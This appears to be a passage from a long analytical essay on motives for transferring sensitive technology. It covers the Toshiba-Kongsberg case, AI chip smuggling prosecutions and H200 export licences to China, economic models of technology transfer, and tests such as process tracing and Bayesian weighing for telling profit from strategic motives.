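In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker 50.8 percent owned by the electronics company Toshiba. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, agreed to provide the computers that guide the machines' cutters. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists four nine-axis machines from 1981, for $17.4 million, and four five-axis machines from 1983,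 for $10.7 million. Each nine-axis machine was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

Both companies needed export licences, and both lied to get them. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that its MBP-110 was a "TDP 70/110", a two-axis machine for an electric power utility in Leningrad. It shipped the machines with a two-axis controller attached and arranged to fit the real controller in the Soviet Union. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its computers were for simpler equipment. When Soviet engineers visited the Japanese factory, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, Toshiba Machine's staff demonstrated only the simple functions during working hours and the rest after everyone else had gone home. The company also split the proceeds of one shipment between two half-year accounts so that the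 jump in sales would not stand out.

A Wako Koeki employee, Kazuo Kumagai, informed COCOM, allegedly after failing to get money for his silence. Toshiba Machine's staff burned documents in the factory furnaces and kept to their story until the police questioned them in 1987.

### Why the company did it

Toshiba Machine's motive is unusually well documented because a court had to consider it when passing sentence. *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (Tokyo District Court, 1988) traces the trade to 1975, when the company turned to communist countries to replace orders lost in the oil shock. According to the judgment, the Soviet Union was a good customer because its planned economy had stable demand, and the state could be relied on to pay and asked for little service afterwards.

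Competition mattered too. In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine refused a Soviet request for advanced milling machines, and a French firm, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled the order. When the Soviets tried again, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". This account comes from a law firm that Toshiba hired while Congress was considering sanctions, so the law firm had an interest in blaming a French company. But the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that a Norwegian investigation also named Ratier-Forest as a suspect, along with companies in West Germany and Italy.

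The kind of competition Gheorghe described in the nuclear market makes restraint seem pointless, and COCOM had no good answer to it. Wrubel writes that an American company, Cyril Bath, applied in 1976 to sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington at first refused, then relented because France was already selling similar ones. COCOM blocked the sale anyway because the French had never admitted to theirs. Cyril Bath had asked permission and lost the order, which could discourage other exporters from asking.

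The court found that neither of the two men convicted over the Toshiba sale sought personal profit. One had disliked the plan but followed his superiors' instructions, and the other was responsible for Soviet orders and worried that they were falling. Profit drove the company's decision, but these two were mostly doing what their employer wanted.

The criminal penalties did little to offset the gain. The limitation period for the machines had expired, so prosecutors could charge only a later shipment of cutter heads and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* puts the company's fine at about $15,700, less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines. Both prison sentences were suspended. The Japanese government's one-year ban on exports to communist countries cost the company far more, an estimated total of over $100 million. Its parent,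 Toshiba, which denied knowing about the sales, faced an American import ban that could have cost it $2.8 billion a year. The managers who took the risk therefore exposed their parent company to most of the potential cost.

It is less clear whether the Japanese state was only a victim. The court describes officials who trusted the application forms. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports of a ministry memo telling the company how to get around the COCOM rules. If the memo was real, someone in the ministry put exports ahead of the embargo, which is still a commercial motive. In neither account did anyone in Tokyo have a reason to help the Soviet navy become quieter.

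### How much harm the machines did

American officials described the damage as severe. A Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor that, according to a secret assessment, the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development (*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*). Recovering the lost advantage would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion. Other estimates ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, and such a wide range suggests that nobody had a reliable method.

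The main objection, raised by Japanese critics, is that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before any of the machines arrived. The naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected the newest classes, the Sierra and the Akula, which the Soviets had launched by mid-1984. Kumagai, who had interpreted for the Japanese technicians, said the machines were not fully tested until that autumn. He added that two of them went to a shipyard that built only surface vessels.

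A history of submarine detection on the Federation of American Scientists website helps reconcile the two sides. The Victor III submarine, first deployed in 1978, was already quieter than the US Navy had expected, so the improvement began without Toshiba. But in 1984 the navy's chief testified that his forces could still find the Victor III by listening for low-frequency sounds, including those of its propeller blades. This suggests that the Soviets had dealt with the machinery noise first and that the propeller remained a weakness. According to the history, the nine-axis machines helped fix it on the Akula. Given Kumagai's dates, they probably did more for later Akulas than for the first.

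The Tokyo court noted that Toshiba Machine had not meant the machines for military use and that nobody had proved harm to international security. The company may well have told itself the same thing, but it had disguised the machines, so it at least knew that other governments would object.

### AI chips through Malaysia and Singapore

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and smugglers soon adopted methods similar to those Toshiba Machine had used. The main difference is that most of the smugglers are middlemen who deceive the manufacturer as well as the government.

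The best-documented case so far is Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan whose company, Hao Global, had been dormant for ten years when he began buying Nvidia chips in October 2024. According to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Over about seven months, they exported or tried to export H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, which companies use to train and run AI models.

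Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina, using a vacant office suite as his business address, and acknowledged in writing that they could not leave the country without a licence. He flew out to inspect the first batch, worth $10.8 million, then shipped it to Singapore as "Computer Servers" and on to Hong Kong. Prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that more than $50 million in wire transfers linked to China had paid for the scheme, and that sentencing was set for 18 February 2026.

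That financing makes Hsu look more like a purchasing agent for the buyer than a seller with a stock of chips. He had little of his own capital at risk, so his R was whatever he could keep from the transfers. The source of the money doesn't prove that the Chinese state was behind it, since a Chinese company that needed chips would have paid in the same way.

The case against Greg Lui involves larger sums, but he has not been convicted. Federal agents arrested Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in California, on 1 October 2026, two days after prosecutors filed the indictment. He allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say that he gave manufacturers documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where the same servers needed no licence, and had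 freight companies send the servers on to China.

The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* describes one transaction from the indictment. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or some $280,000 each, and the packing list shows they went to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024. Lui pleaded not guilty on 5 October, according to World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*, and the judge allowed bail of about $1.5 million.

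In a third, larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of them, Ting-Wei Sun, has admitted his part, which according to the indictment included staging dummy servers for a government inspector. The company is not a defendant and says it knew nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that workers used hair dryers to move serial numbers from real servers to the dummies.

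| Defendant | Value of goods | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Ting-Wei Sun | About $2.5 billion, with others | Pleaded guilty, October 2026 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Super Micro co-founder | Same case | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial at the last report |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang, sales manager | Same case | Charged; a fugitive |
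| Greg Lui | More than $300 million | Pleaded not guilty, October 2026 |

American officials attribute the smuggling to greed. A federal prosecutor announcing the charges against Lui promised to pursue people "who put our national security at risk for profit". Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the law, but not why he broke it, so a guilty plea doesn't establish motive. Money is still the most likely one. If Hsu had kept only 5 percent of $160 million, he would have made $8 million, which could motivate someone with no sympathy for China.

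The expected punishment may also look small compared with such sums. The conspiracy charge against Lui carries up to 20 years in prison, but Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that one defendant received a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. This is only one case, and courts have yet to sentence the defendants in the largest ones.

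### Governments that trade with the enemy

Governments also sell to their rivals knowingly, sometimes in the middle of a war. The political scientist Mariya Grinberg set out to explain this in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021). Trade brings in revenue that a state at war badly needs, but it also benefits the enemy. Grinberg's central idea is that this benefit takes time to become military power, and that the time varies by product.

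An enemy can use artillery shells the day they arrive, but a machine tool helps it only after it has installed the tool, trained workers, made parts and assembled weapons from them. If that takes three years, a government that expects a six-month war can sell the machine tool for profit while refusing to sell shells. If it comes to expect a five-year war, it should stop selling the machine tool too. The theory therefore predicts that states will set policy product by product and ban more products as they expect a longer war, though they may exempt trade that their own economies cannot do without.

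In the formula, E depends on whether the goods will matter before the fighting ends. A government that is neither careless nor corrupt can therefore have a reason to sell goods to an enemy if it expects the war to end before they matter. This also explains why COCOM restricted machine tools. The Cold War had no expected end, so the West could not rely on the years it would take for a milling machine delivered to Leningrad to result in a quieter submarine.

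Grinberg's theory is about how governments set policy, so it cannot account for Toshiba Machine or Hsu, who violated government policy. It also has to be applied carefully in peacetime, because a government can't compare conversion time with the length of a war that may never begin and has to guess when a confrontation might come.

### When a stronger rival is good for the leader

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a technology leader's decision whether to share its better production methods with a poorer rival. The methods are dual-use in the broadest sense, since they make a country equally better at producing arms and consumer goods.

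The model works in two stages. First, the leader decides whether to offer the technology and the laggard whether to accept it, and either can block the transfer. Then each country divides its effective resources, H, between guns, G, and butter, X, so that X = H − G. With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes its own butter. Otherwise there is conflict, and they divide all the butter in proportion to their guns. Country 1 therefore expects to consume

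σX₁ + (1 − σ) × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (X₁ + X₂)

A technology transfer makes the laggard more productive, so there is more butter to win in a conflict, but it also leads both countries to arm more. Whether the leader gains depends on how far behind the laggard is. A very poor laggard puts all its resources into guns, because it can gain more by fighting over the leader's output than by producing its own. Any improvement then goes entirely into arms, and the leader loses. Once the laggard's resources exceed (1 − σ)/(3 + σ) of the leader's, it also makes butter, and further improvement helps the leader.

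The table gives the model's results for a leader with resources of 100 and an even chance of peace.

| Laggard's resources | Laggard's guns | Leader's guns | Leader's expected consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8.1 | 82.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.5 | 68.1 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 65.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 75.0 |

If the laggard starts at 10 and can absorb only enough technology to reach 20, the leader will block the transfer. If it can absorb everything and reach 100, the leader will agree. If it starts at 2, the leader will refuse even a complete transfer and the laggard will stay poor, which Camacho and colleagues call a low-technology trap. A better chance of peace makes the leader more willing to transfer technology. At σ = 0.9, the leader gains slightly even when the laggard moves only from 10 to 20.

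They also tested the theory on patents that inventors took out abroad between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions to measure conflict. Transfers from leaders to laggards were less frequent than other transfers where there was conflict, where the technological gap was wide and where the laggard was less able to absorb technology. This fits the model, but patents are a rough measure of technology transfer. Companies file them where they expect to sell and want protection from copying, so a company may file none in a sanctioned country simply because it has no customers there.

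The model implies that the United States would gain from every small improvement in Chinese technology, and that export controls would be a mistake. This is because the turning point is never above a third of the leader's resources, even when conflict is certain, and China's economy is well over half the size of America's. This surprising result is a reason to doubt that the model fits the case. The model's leader cares only about how much it consumes and suffers no lasting loss of position if it fares badly in a conflict, whereas American officials worry about such a loss. The model also leaves out the price of the technology, and it assumes that each government acts for the whole country, so it doesn't account for companies that lobby for licences.

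### Licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025, the day prosecutors announced Hsu's guilty plea, President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. The H200 was one of the chips Hsu had been smuggling. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that Nvidia praised the decision, while Democrats and critics of China denounced it.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such chip exports and began considering each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports to China and Macau could not exceed half of the quantity shipped to American customers, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening procedures.

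Trump had announced that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. It collects this share as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the chips are routed through the United States. The licence lets Nvidia pay a fixed charge instead of risking punishment.

The government's 25% share of the sales is too small to explain the policy. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The government's share of that is $600 million, which it spends in under an hour. Nvidia's earnings are a more plausible explanation, because they pay for research and support American suppliers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the licences by saying they would "strengthen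 the American technology ecosystem".

The other official argument is that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on them. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of a weaker Nvidia chip by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. If Chinese firms buy Nvidia chips, domestic chipmakers such as Huawei lose revenue that would fund their next designs, and Washington can still cut off supply.

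This resembles a strategic motive, but no third state is involved. The claim is about E, the harm from a stronger recipient. Supporters say the sale weakens China in the long run, even though it gives China more computing power now. Critics think the immediate gain matters more. The rule's conditions suggest that the government shared some of the critics' concern, because officials who believed that every chip sold weakened China would have had little reason to limit the number, except to protect supplies at home.

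Under Grinberg's theory, the disagreement depends on how long the competition in AI will last. A chip converts quickly, since a company can train a model on it within months. It also loses value quickly, and the H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's best. If the next few years are decisive, the chips will matter in time and the United States should keep them. If the competition lasts for decades, these chips will be obsolete long before it ends, and the health of each country's chip industry will matter more. A longer contest is therefore a reason to refuse to sell a machine tool that lasts thirty years, but it may be a reason to sell a chip that is outdated in five.

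The department's handling of the licences has also drawn criticism. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a *New York Times* investigation of New Matrix, an approved buyer that listed an empty building as its address and whose owners had ties to a restricted investment firm. Such a sale is hard to justify as a way of making a rival dependent, because it is unclear who would come to depend on the chips.

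Beijing did the most to frustrate the plan. In July 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside the mainland, and that Chinese-made chips had by then come to dominate the market. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

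China's restrictions lend some support to the American reasoning, since a government that saw no danger in dependence would have let its companies buy what they wanted. But they also show the plan's weakness, which is that it could work only if Beijing allowed it. Too few chips arrived to test the critics' fears either.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Huang, the strongest advocate of the sales, had lost his job the week before, and that the company was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. The day before the announcement, the government had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote use of the hardware. Like the resale of AI model access, remote use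 requires no shipment to China.

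## Which tests can tell the motives apart?

Seven kinds of evidence about motive recur in the cases so far: the price, the range of buyers, the timing, the completeness of the transfer, who received the money, whom the seller deceived, and how the seller responded to sanctions or to an offer of compensation. An investigator can look for all of them without asking the seller, but each can mislead.

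### Price and customers

A seller motivated by profit charges what the buyer will pay, while a supplier that wants the buyer to be stronger may lend, discount or give. Free tanks for Thailand and "loaned" nuclear parts for China are the clearest examples. A low price is weaker evidence of strategy than a gift. Chinese weapons were cheap in the 1980s, but Byman and Cliff explain that most were copies of Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so the price reflected their dated designs. They also note that advanced Russian weapons came onto the market at cut-rate prices after the Soviet collapse. Russia discounted them because it was desperate for cash, so its low prices were not a sign of strategy.

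The seller's cost is a better benchmark than the market price for judging whether a sale was meant to make a profit. Suppose a missile costs 4 to build and usually sells for 10. A seller that accepts 6 has undercut the market by 40 percent and still made 2. It loses money only below 4, and even then it may expect to recover the loss on spare parts and later orders. Barter makes profit harder to calculate, since someone has to put a value on centrifuge know-how or North Korean missiles, and a bomb design has no market price. A high price does not rule out a strategic motive either, because a supplier that would have given the goods away may still charge a customer who can afford them.

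A seller's list of customers is weaker evidence of motive than it seems. A seller who wants money should deal with anyone able to pay, including both sides of a war, while a supplier trying to weaken one state should arm that state's enemies and refuse its friends. But Byman and Cliff observe that China was one of the few countries willing to sell to Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Customers whom most suppliers refuse must buy from whoever is left, and many of them are on bad terms with Washington, which often leads the refusals. Even a seller with no political aims would end up arming America's enemies if it ignored the embargoes. Knowing which paying customers the seller had turned away would help, but refusals seldom leave a public record.

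Two recent accounts of Chinese arms exports disagree about the main motive. *China's Arms Sales Philosophy in the Arab World* describes the policy as "business only and business first", with China ready to sell to any state in the region and rarely threatening to stop. *Weapons of Influence* treats profit as secondary and emphasises how China uses sales to protect its investments abroad and to build ties with influential officers, for example in Latin America. A long list of customers is consistent with both accounts, because a state that wants influence everywhere also sells everywhere. The rarity of threats is better evidence, since a supplier that sells for leverage should sometimes use it. Even if *Weapons of Influence* is right, influence over the buyer belongs in the same category as the money, as Saudi recognition did.

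### Timing and completeness

Transfers made for profit should follow budget cuts and lost orders, as the M-9 missile did, while strategic transfers should follow a new threat, as Soviet help to China followed the Taiwan Strait crisis. The test should use the date the supplier decided, which can be years before anyone notices the transfer. China's missile and nuclear transfers became known in the late 1980s, just as its ordinary arms sales began to collapse, but according to Byman and Cliff, China had decided on them well before the slump. The slump therefore can't have caused them, though the budget cuts of the early 1980s could have.

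A change in the buyer's situation can also make the timing of sales look like evidence of the seller's motive. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iran bought submarines, fighters and tanks from Russia, and it turned back to China for conventional arms only after Russia promised in 1995 to sign no new contracts with Iran. A rise in Chinese sales at that point would be due to Iran's lack of alternatives, so it would not be evidence of what China wanted.

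Some scholars assign motives to whole periods. Bitzinger, whose 1991 study stressed hard currency, describes four waves of Chinese arms exports in *How China weaponizes overseas arms sales* (Asia Times, 2019): ideological in the 1950s and 1960s, geopolitical until the early 1980s, commercial until the 2000s, and competitive since. Byman and Cliff, however, thought strategy already outweighed commerce in the 1990s. A period label is a reasonable first guess about a sale's motive, but China sold Pakistan the cut-price ring magnets in the middle of the commercial wave.

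The completeness of a transfer is more informative. A supplier that wants the recipient to succeed has reason to send trainers, current versions of the technology and help when something breaks, while one that wants repeat orders has reason to keep its customer dependent. Sand (2021) points out in *Sharing Vulcan's Secrets*, an MIT doctoral dissertation, that a state can withdraw from an alliance or stop delivering arms, but cannot take back the ability to produce weapons. A supplier that shares this ability gives up future sales and control, so it probably has a strong reason for doing so.

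China provided Pakistan with facilities to make tanks, jet trainers, anti-tank missiles and portable anti-aircraft missiles, which fits the two countries' shared rivalry with India. However, it also sent Iran entire chemical factories and may have helped build Iran's large missile plant at Isfahan. Iran wanted to avoid depending on imports and could pay to do so. A commercial seller may be happy to supply such a customer with a factory, which is a more expensive product than a missile.

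Gaps in a transfer are also ambiguous evidence of motive. Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* notes that the United States shared nuclear safety and security technologies with the Soviet Union but withheld key techniques from China and Pakistan, even though an unauthorised launch by either country would also have been dangerous. Complex technology is hard to transfer, so even a supplier that sincerely wants the recipient to have it may leave something out.

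### Who is paid and who is deceived

Payment records help to establish whose motive is in question. A commission paid into an official's foreign bank account gave the official a private reason to approve the sale, but the government may have wanted the sale anyway. Payment to a company reveals even less about the government's motive, because the company expects to be paid whether its government approved the export for revenue or to arm a friend. When the price was below cost, investigators should ask who covered the loss. Companies seldom sell at a loss by choice, so if the treasury reimbursed the company, the government itself chose to support the sale.

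Hiding a sale from one's own government is fairly good evidence that it was private rather than state policy. Toshiba Machine lied to the Japanese ministry that licensed exports, so its sale was not Japan's policy, whatever individual officials may have known. If an exporter tells its own leaders and hides the sale only from Washington, the leaders have approved it, but their motive may be profit or strategy. A person who deceives his own government may still have a strategic motive, as a spy who sides with the buyer does. Ministers who favour a transfer may also avoid learning about it so that they can deny it later, and outsiders can't tell them from ministers whom a smuggler has fooled.

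Another test is whether the supplier hides the transfer from the state the weapon might be aimed at. A bomb can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists. A supplier that wants deterrence therefore has reason to want the transfer to become known eventually, though not before the recipient has finished the weapon. A supplier that wanted only the fee would be content for nobody ever to find out.

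### Sanctions and compensation

Sanctions are a poor test of motive, because in the decision formula a high enough expected punishment stops any transfer. An offer of compensation works better. A seller moved by money should accept an offer that beats the profit, while a supplier that would have delivered for nothing should demand much more. Russia's 1995 agreement to stop signing arms contracts with Iran in return for satellite launches therefore counts against a strategic motive. A refusal is harder to interpret, since the offer may have been too small or benefited the wrong people.

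Another test is to compare how one seller treats different customers under pressure. After American objections, China apparently dropped the sale of M-9 missiles to Syria and later curtailed its military cooperation with Iran, but it went on helping Pakistan's missile programme. This suggests that Pakistan mattered more to Beijing, probably because of India, though Washington may not have pressed equally hard in each case. Byman and Cliff describe keeping Iran's military weak as an American priority and Pakistan as at least a nominal American ally. If the threatened penalty was larger over Iran, China could have given way there without valuing Pakistan more.

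Which European nuclear exporters gave way to pressure in the 1970s depends on what counts as giving way. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), which summarises a British government file from 1977, reports that France was willing to cancel its reprocessing contract with Pakistan, though Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its election on 7 March. It also reports that West Germany and Brazil were both refusing to drop the sensitive parts of their agreement. On this evidence, France looks more flexible than West Germany. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026), which follows Western exporters from 1968 to 1978, finds nearly the reverse. It examines each supplier's "nuclear consciousness", its own idea of what it may properly export, and finds that France's withstood American pressure while West Germany's was comparatively fragile.

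Both findings can be right, because a government can abandon one contract without changing its view of what it is entitled to sell. The two sources agree more closely about Canada. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* finds that Canada turned decisively towards restraint after India's nuclear test in 1974, and the British file records that Canada had already cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan.

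Cleary's study of four American efforts in that decade, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, gives two more reasons for caution. Washington did not consistently put non-proliferation ahead of its other interests, so a government that held out may have faced little pressure. Decisions about making nuclear fuel also tended to depend more on deeper trends than on diplomacy, so a government that gave way may already have been losing interest.

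### The tests applied

The table applies the tests to eight of the transfers described earlier, leaving out evidence that would fit either motive.

| Transfer | Evidence for profit | Evidence for strategy | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union to China, 1958–60 | None | Parts on loan; training; followed a crisis with the United States | Whether Moscow wanted a stronger China or a loyal one |
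| France to Israel, from 1959 | Commercial ties | Weapon design; training; went ahead despite American objections | How much the payment mattered |
| China to Pakistan (nuclear), 1981–86 | Centrifuge knowledge in return | Weapon design; uranium; technicians who stayed | Whether China would have helped without the return |
| West Germany to Brazil, 1970s | Orders for its industry; no weapon design | None | Why Bonn resisted pressure |
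| Russia to China (aircraft), 1990s | Idle factories; demand for hard currency; best weapons kept for India | Licence to build the Su-27 | Where the money went |
| China to Iran and Iraq, 1980s | Sales to both sides; budget cuts; billions of dollars | Iran as a barrier to the Soviet Union | How seriously Beijing took the strategic argument |
| Khan network to Libya, from 1997 | Around $100 million; cash sales to Iran | Weapon design | Whether Pakistan's leaders consented |
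| Toshiba Machine to the Soviet Union, 1981–84 | Lost orders; false export papers | None | Whether a ministry official helped |

Most rows contain evidence for both motives. Libya's purchase included a weapon design, so judged by completeness alone it looks like one of the most strategic transfers in the table, but the price and the other customers suggest a profit motive. No row has a clear result for all seven tests. Counting the tests that favour each motive would be a poor way to decide, because a gift is much stronger evidence than a convenient date.

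### Patterns across many pairs of countries

Statistical studies include pairs of countries that transferred no sensitive technology to each other, so they can show how often countries with a common enemy refrain from helping one another, which an archive on French help to Israel cannot.

Such studies reveal less about any particular transfer. In the made-up example used earlier to examine Kroenig's result, transfers were nine times as frequent among pairs that shared an enemy, and seven transfers occurred among those pairs. At the rate found among the other pairs, fewer than one would have occurred. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about six of the seven would not have happened without the shared enemy. But the calculation does not identify which six, and all seven may also have required payment.

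Kroenig's variables describe countries, whereas most of the seven tests concern deals. A researcher could add the price, the training and the degree of concealment for every transfer, but would have to leave many entries blank. The gaps would not be random, because historians know most about deals that went wrong or that governments later boasted of. Kroenig therefore follows the statistical chapter of *Exporting the Bomb* with one on France and Israel and another on Pakistan and other suppliers.

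### Reading the archives

Historians and political scientists use process tracing to study a single decision. They reconstruct it step by step and look for the evidence that should exist if each explanation were true.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible. If Pakistan sent centrifuges to Iran as state policy, someone in authority must have known and consented. Proof that nobody did would rule out state policy, but proof that a general consented would only leave it possible, since the general could have been bribed.

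A smoking-gun test works the other way round. Passing it strongly supports an explanation, while failing it only weakens the explanation. BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, explains the name with the example of a suspect found holding a recently fired gun. This is strong evidence of guilt, but most murderers are never found that way. For a strategic transfer, the smoking gun might be minutes in which a minister orders delivery regardless of payment because the weapons will tie down a rival. General Beg's claim that Pakistan wanted to constrain the United States is much weaker evidence, because he made it afterwards and had a reputation to protect. Deng's question about how much money the missile sale had made is also less conclusive evidence of a profit motive than it sounds, because a leader could ask this about a sale he had approved in order to win Saudi recognition.

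Sand's dissertation uses process tracing on more than 40,000 pages of archival documents. It examines how Britain and the United States decided to share military technology with each other, Japan and the Soviet Union during and between the world wars. His theory predicts that leaders share technology when they face a severe threat to the survival of their state or the organisation they lead. It also predicts that they share more or less freely depending on how likely a future adversary is to obtain the technology and how soon it will be obsolete.

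Archives on this scale can show who took part in a decision, when they learned what they knew, and whether they worried about leaks before agreeing or only afterwards. They also record what officials expected, which hindsight tends to distort. Japan fought on Britain's side in the First World War and against it in the Second, and a historian needs papers from the time to find out how likely British officials had thought this reversal was.

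The same papers may not settle whether a supplier wanted money or wanted to weaken a third state. Sand's theory concerns threats, and a threat to an organisation can be financial. If a weapons bureau shares its designs because it will otherwise lose its budget, its papers might confirm the theory even though the motive is closer to profit than to strategy. Minutes also seldom record what officials would have done without payment, because nobody had to decide that.

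Sometimes the gain a state seeks from a transfer is itself strategic. In 1940 a British mission took the cavity magnetron, a device that made compact and powerful radar possible, to the United States, which was not yet at war. In return, Britain wanted access to American laboratories and factories to help it fight Germany. Historians could not separate the two motives by finding more documents, because Britain wanted that access in order to harm its enemy.

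Archives can also reveal reasons that fit neither category. *From Bonn with Love* (Bandarra 2021) draws on West German papers to identify three main interests behind the 1975 nuclear agreement with Brazil: strengthening the governing coalition, boosting West Germany's nuclear industry, and making the jet-nozzle method of enriching uranium viable. The last two are commercial. The first resembles the domestic advantage that Brooks and Wohlforth say leaders may seek. None of the three depends on making Brazil a problem for a third country, which strengthens the case against a strategic motive.

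Few recent cases allow archival research. Historians can now read the files of British and American officials from the 1940s, but they have no comparable access to China's decisions on Pakistan or Russia's on Iran. Private sellers may destroy their papers, as Toshiba Machine's staff did when they burned theirs in the factory furnaces.

### Weighing conflicting evidence

Most investigators must therefore combine several imperfect clues, which they can do with Bayesian reasoning. They start with the odds of one explanation against the other before considering the clues, then multiply those odds by how many times likelier each clue would be under the first explanation than under the second.

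*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) sets out guidelines for applying Bayes' rule to historical cases. An appendix reworks Fairfield's earlier article on taxing economic elites in unequal democracies, replacing the process-tracing tests with explicit probabilities. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) points out that Bayesian logic underlies process tracing, so the approach can also help researchers who would rather not write down numbers.

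Invented figures show how the two kinds of test fit this logic. For a hoop test, suppose that a trace would appear in 95 percent of cases of state policy and 50 percent of cases of private business. Finding the trace multiplies the odds of state policy over private business by only 1.9, while not finding it divides them by ten. For a smoking-gun test, suppose that a document would turn up in 20 percent of strategic cases and 1 percent of profit-driven ones. Finding the document multiplies the odds of strategy over profit by 20, while not finding it lowers them by only about a fifth.

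In another invented example, a government has sold missiles to a country at war, and analysts first consider profit and strategy equally likely motives, so the odds are 1 to 1. They learn that the government also sold missiles to the other side, which they judge six times as likely if the motive was profit. The odds in favor of profit become 6 to 1. Then they discover that the price was below the market price, which they judge five times as likely if the motive was strategy. Dividing 6 by 5 leaves odds of 1.2 to 1, or a probability of about 55 percent that the sale was profit-driven.

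The two strong clues together have barely changed the analysts' estimate, so the answer depends heavily on their other assumptions. If they had initially thought strategy three times as likely as profit, the final odds of profit would be 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29 percent. The multiplication also assumes that the clues are independent once the motive is known. They might not be, because a profit-driven seller clearing surplus stock would sell cheaply to everyone. Low prices would then be common among profit-driven sellers who supply both sides, and the discount might be only twice as likely under strategy. With the analysts' original starting odds, the final odds of profit would then be 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

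The example so far also leaves out mixed motives. The table below adds them, keeps the original ratios of six and five, and starts with all three possibilities equally likely.

| Motive | Chance of selling to both sides | Chance of a below-market price | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-driven | 30% | 10% | 0.030 | 32% |
| Strategic | 5% | 50% | 0.025 | 26% |
| Mixed | 10% | 40% | 0.040 | 42% |

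Profit is still 1.2 times as likely as strategy, but a mixed motive is now more likely than either. Analysts who considered only two explanations would have put profit at 55 percent without noticing that they had left out the most likely one. Someone still has to estimate the percentages, and two experts on the arms trade could reasonably disagree about all six, but writing them down at least shows where they disagree.

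### What no test resolves

Even a perfect experiment can mislead when either money or strategy alone would have been enough to motivate the transfer. If the supplier's quarrel with a third state ends and the sales continue, an observer will conclude that only money mattered. If instead the buyer stops paying and the deliveries continue, the observer will conclude that only strategy mattered.

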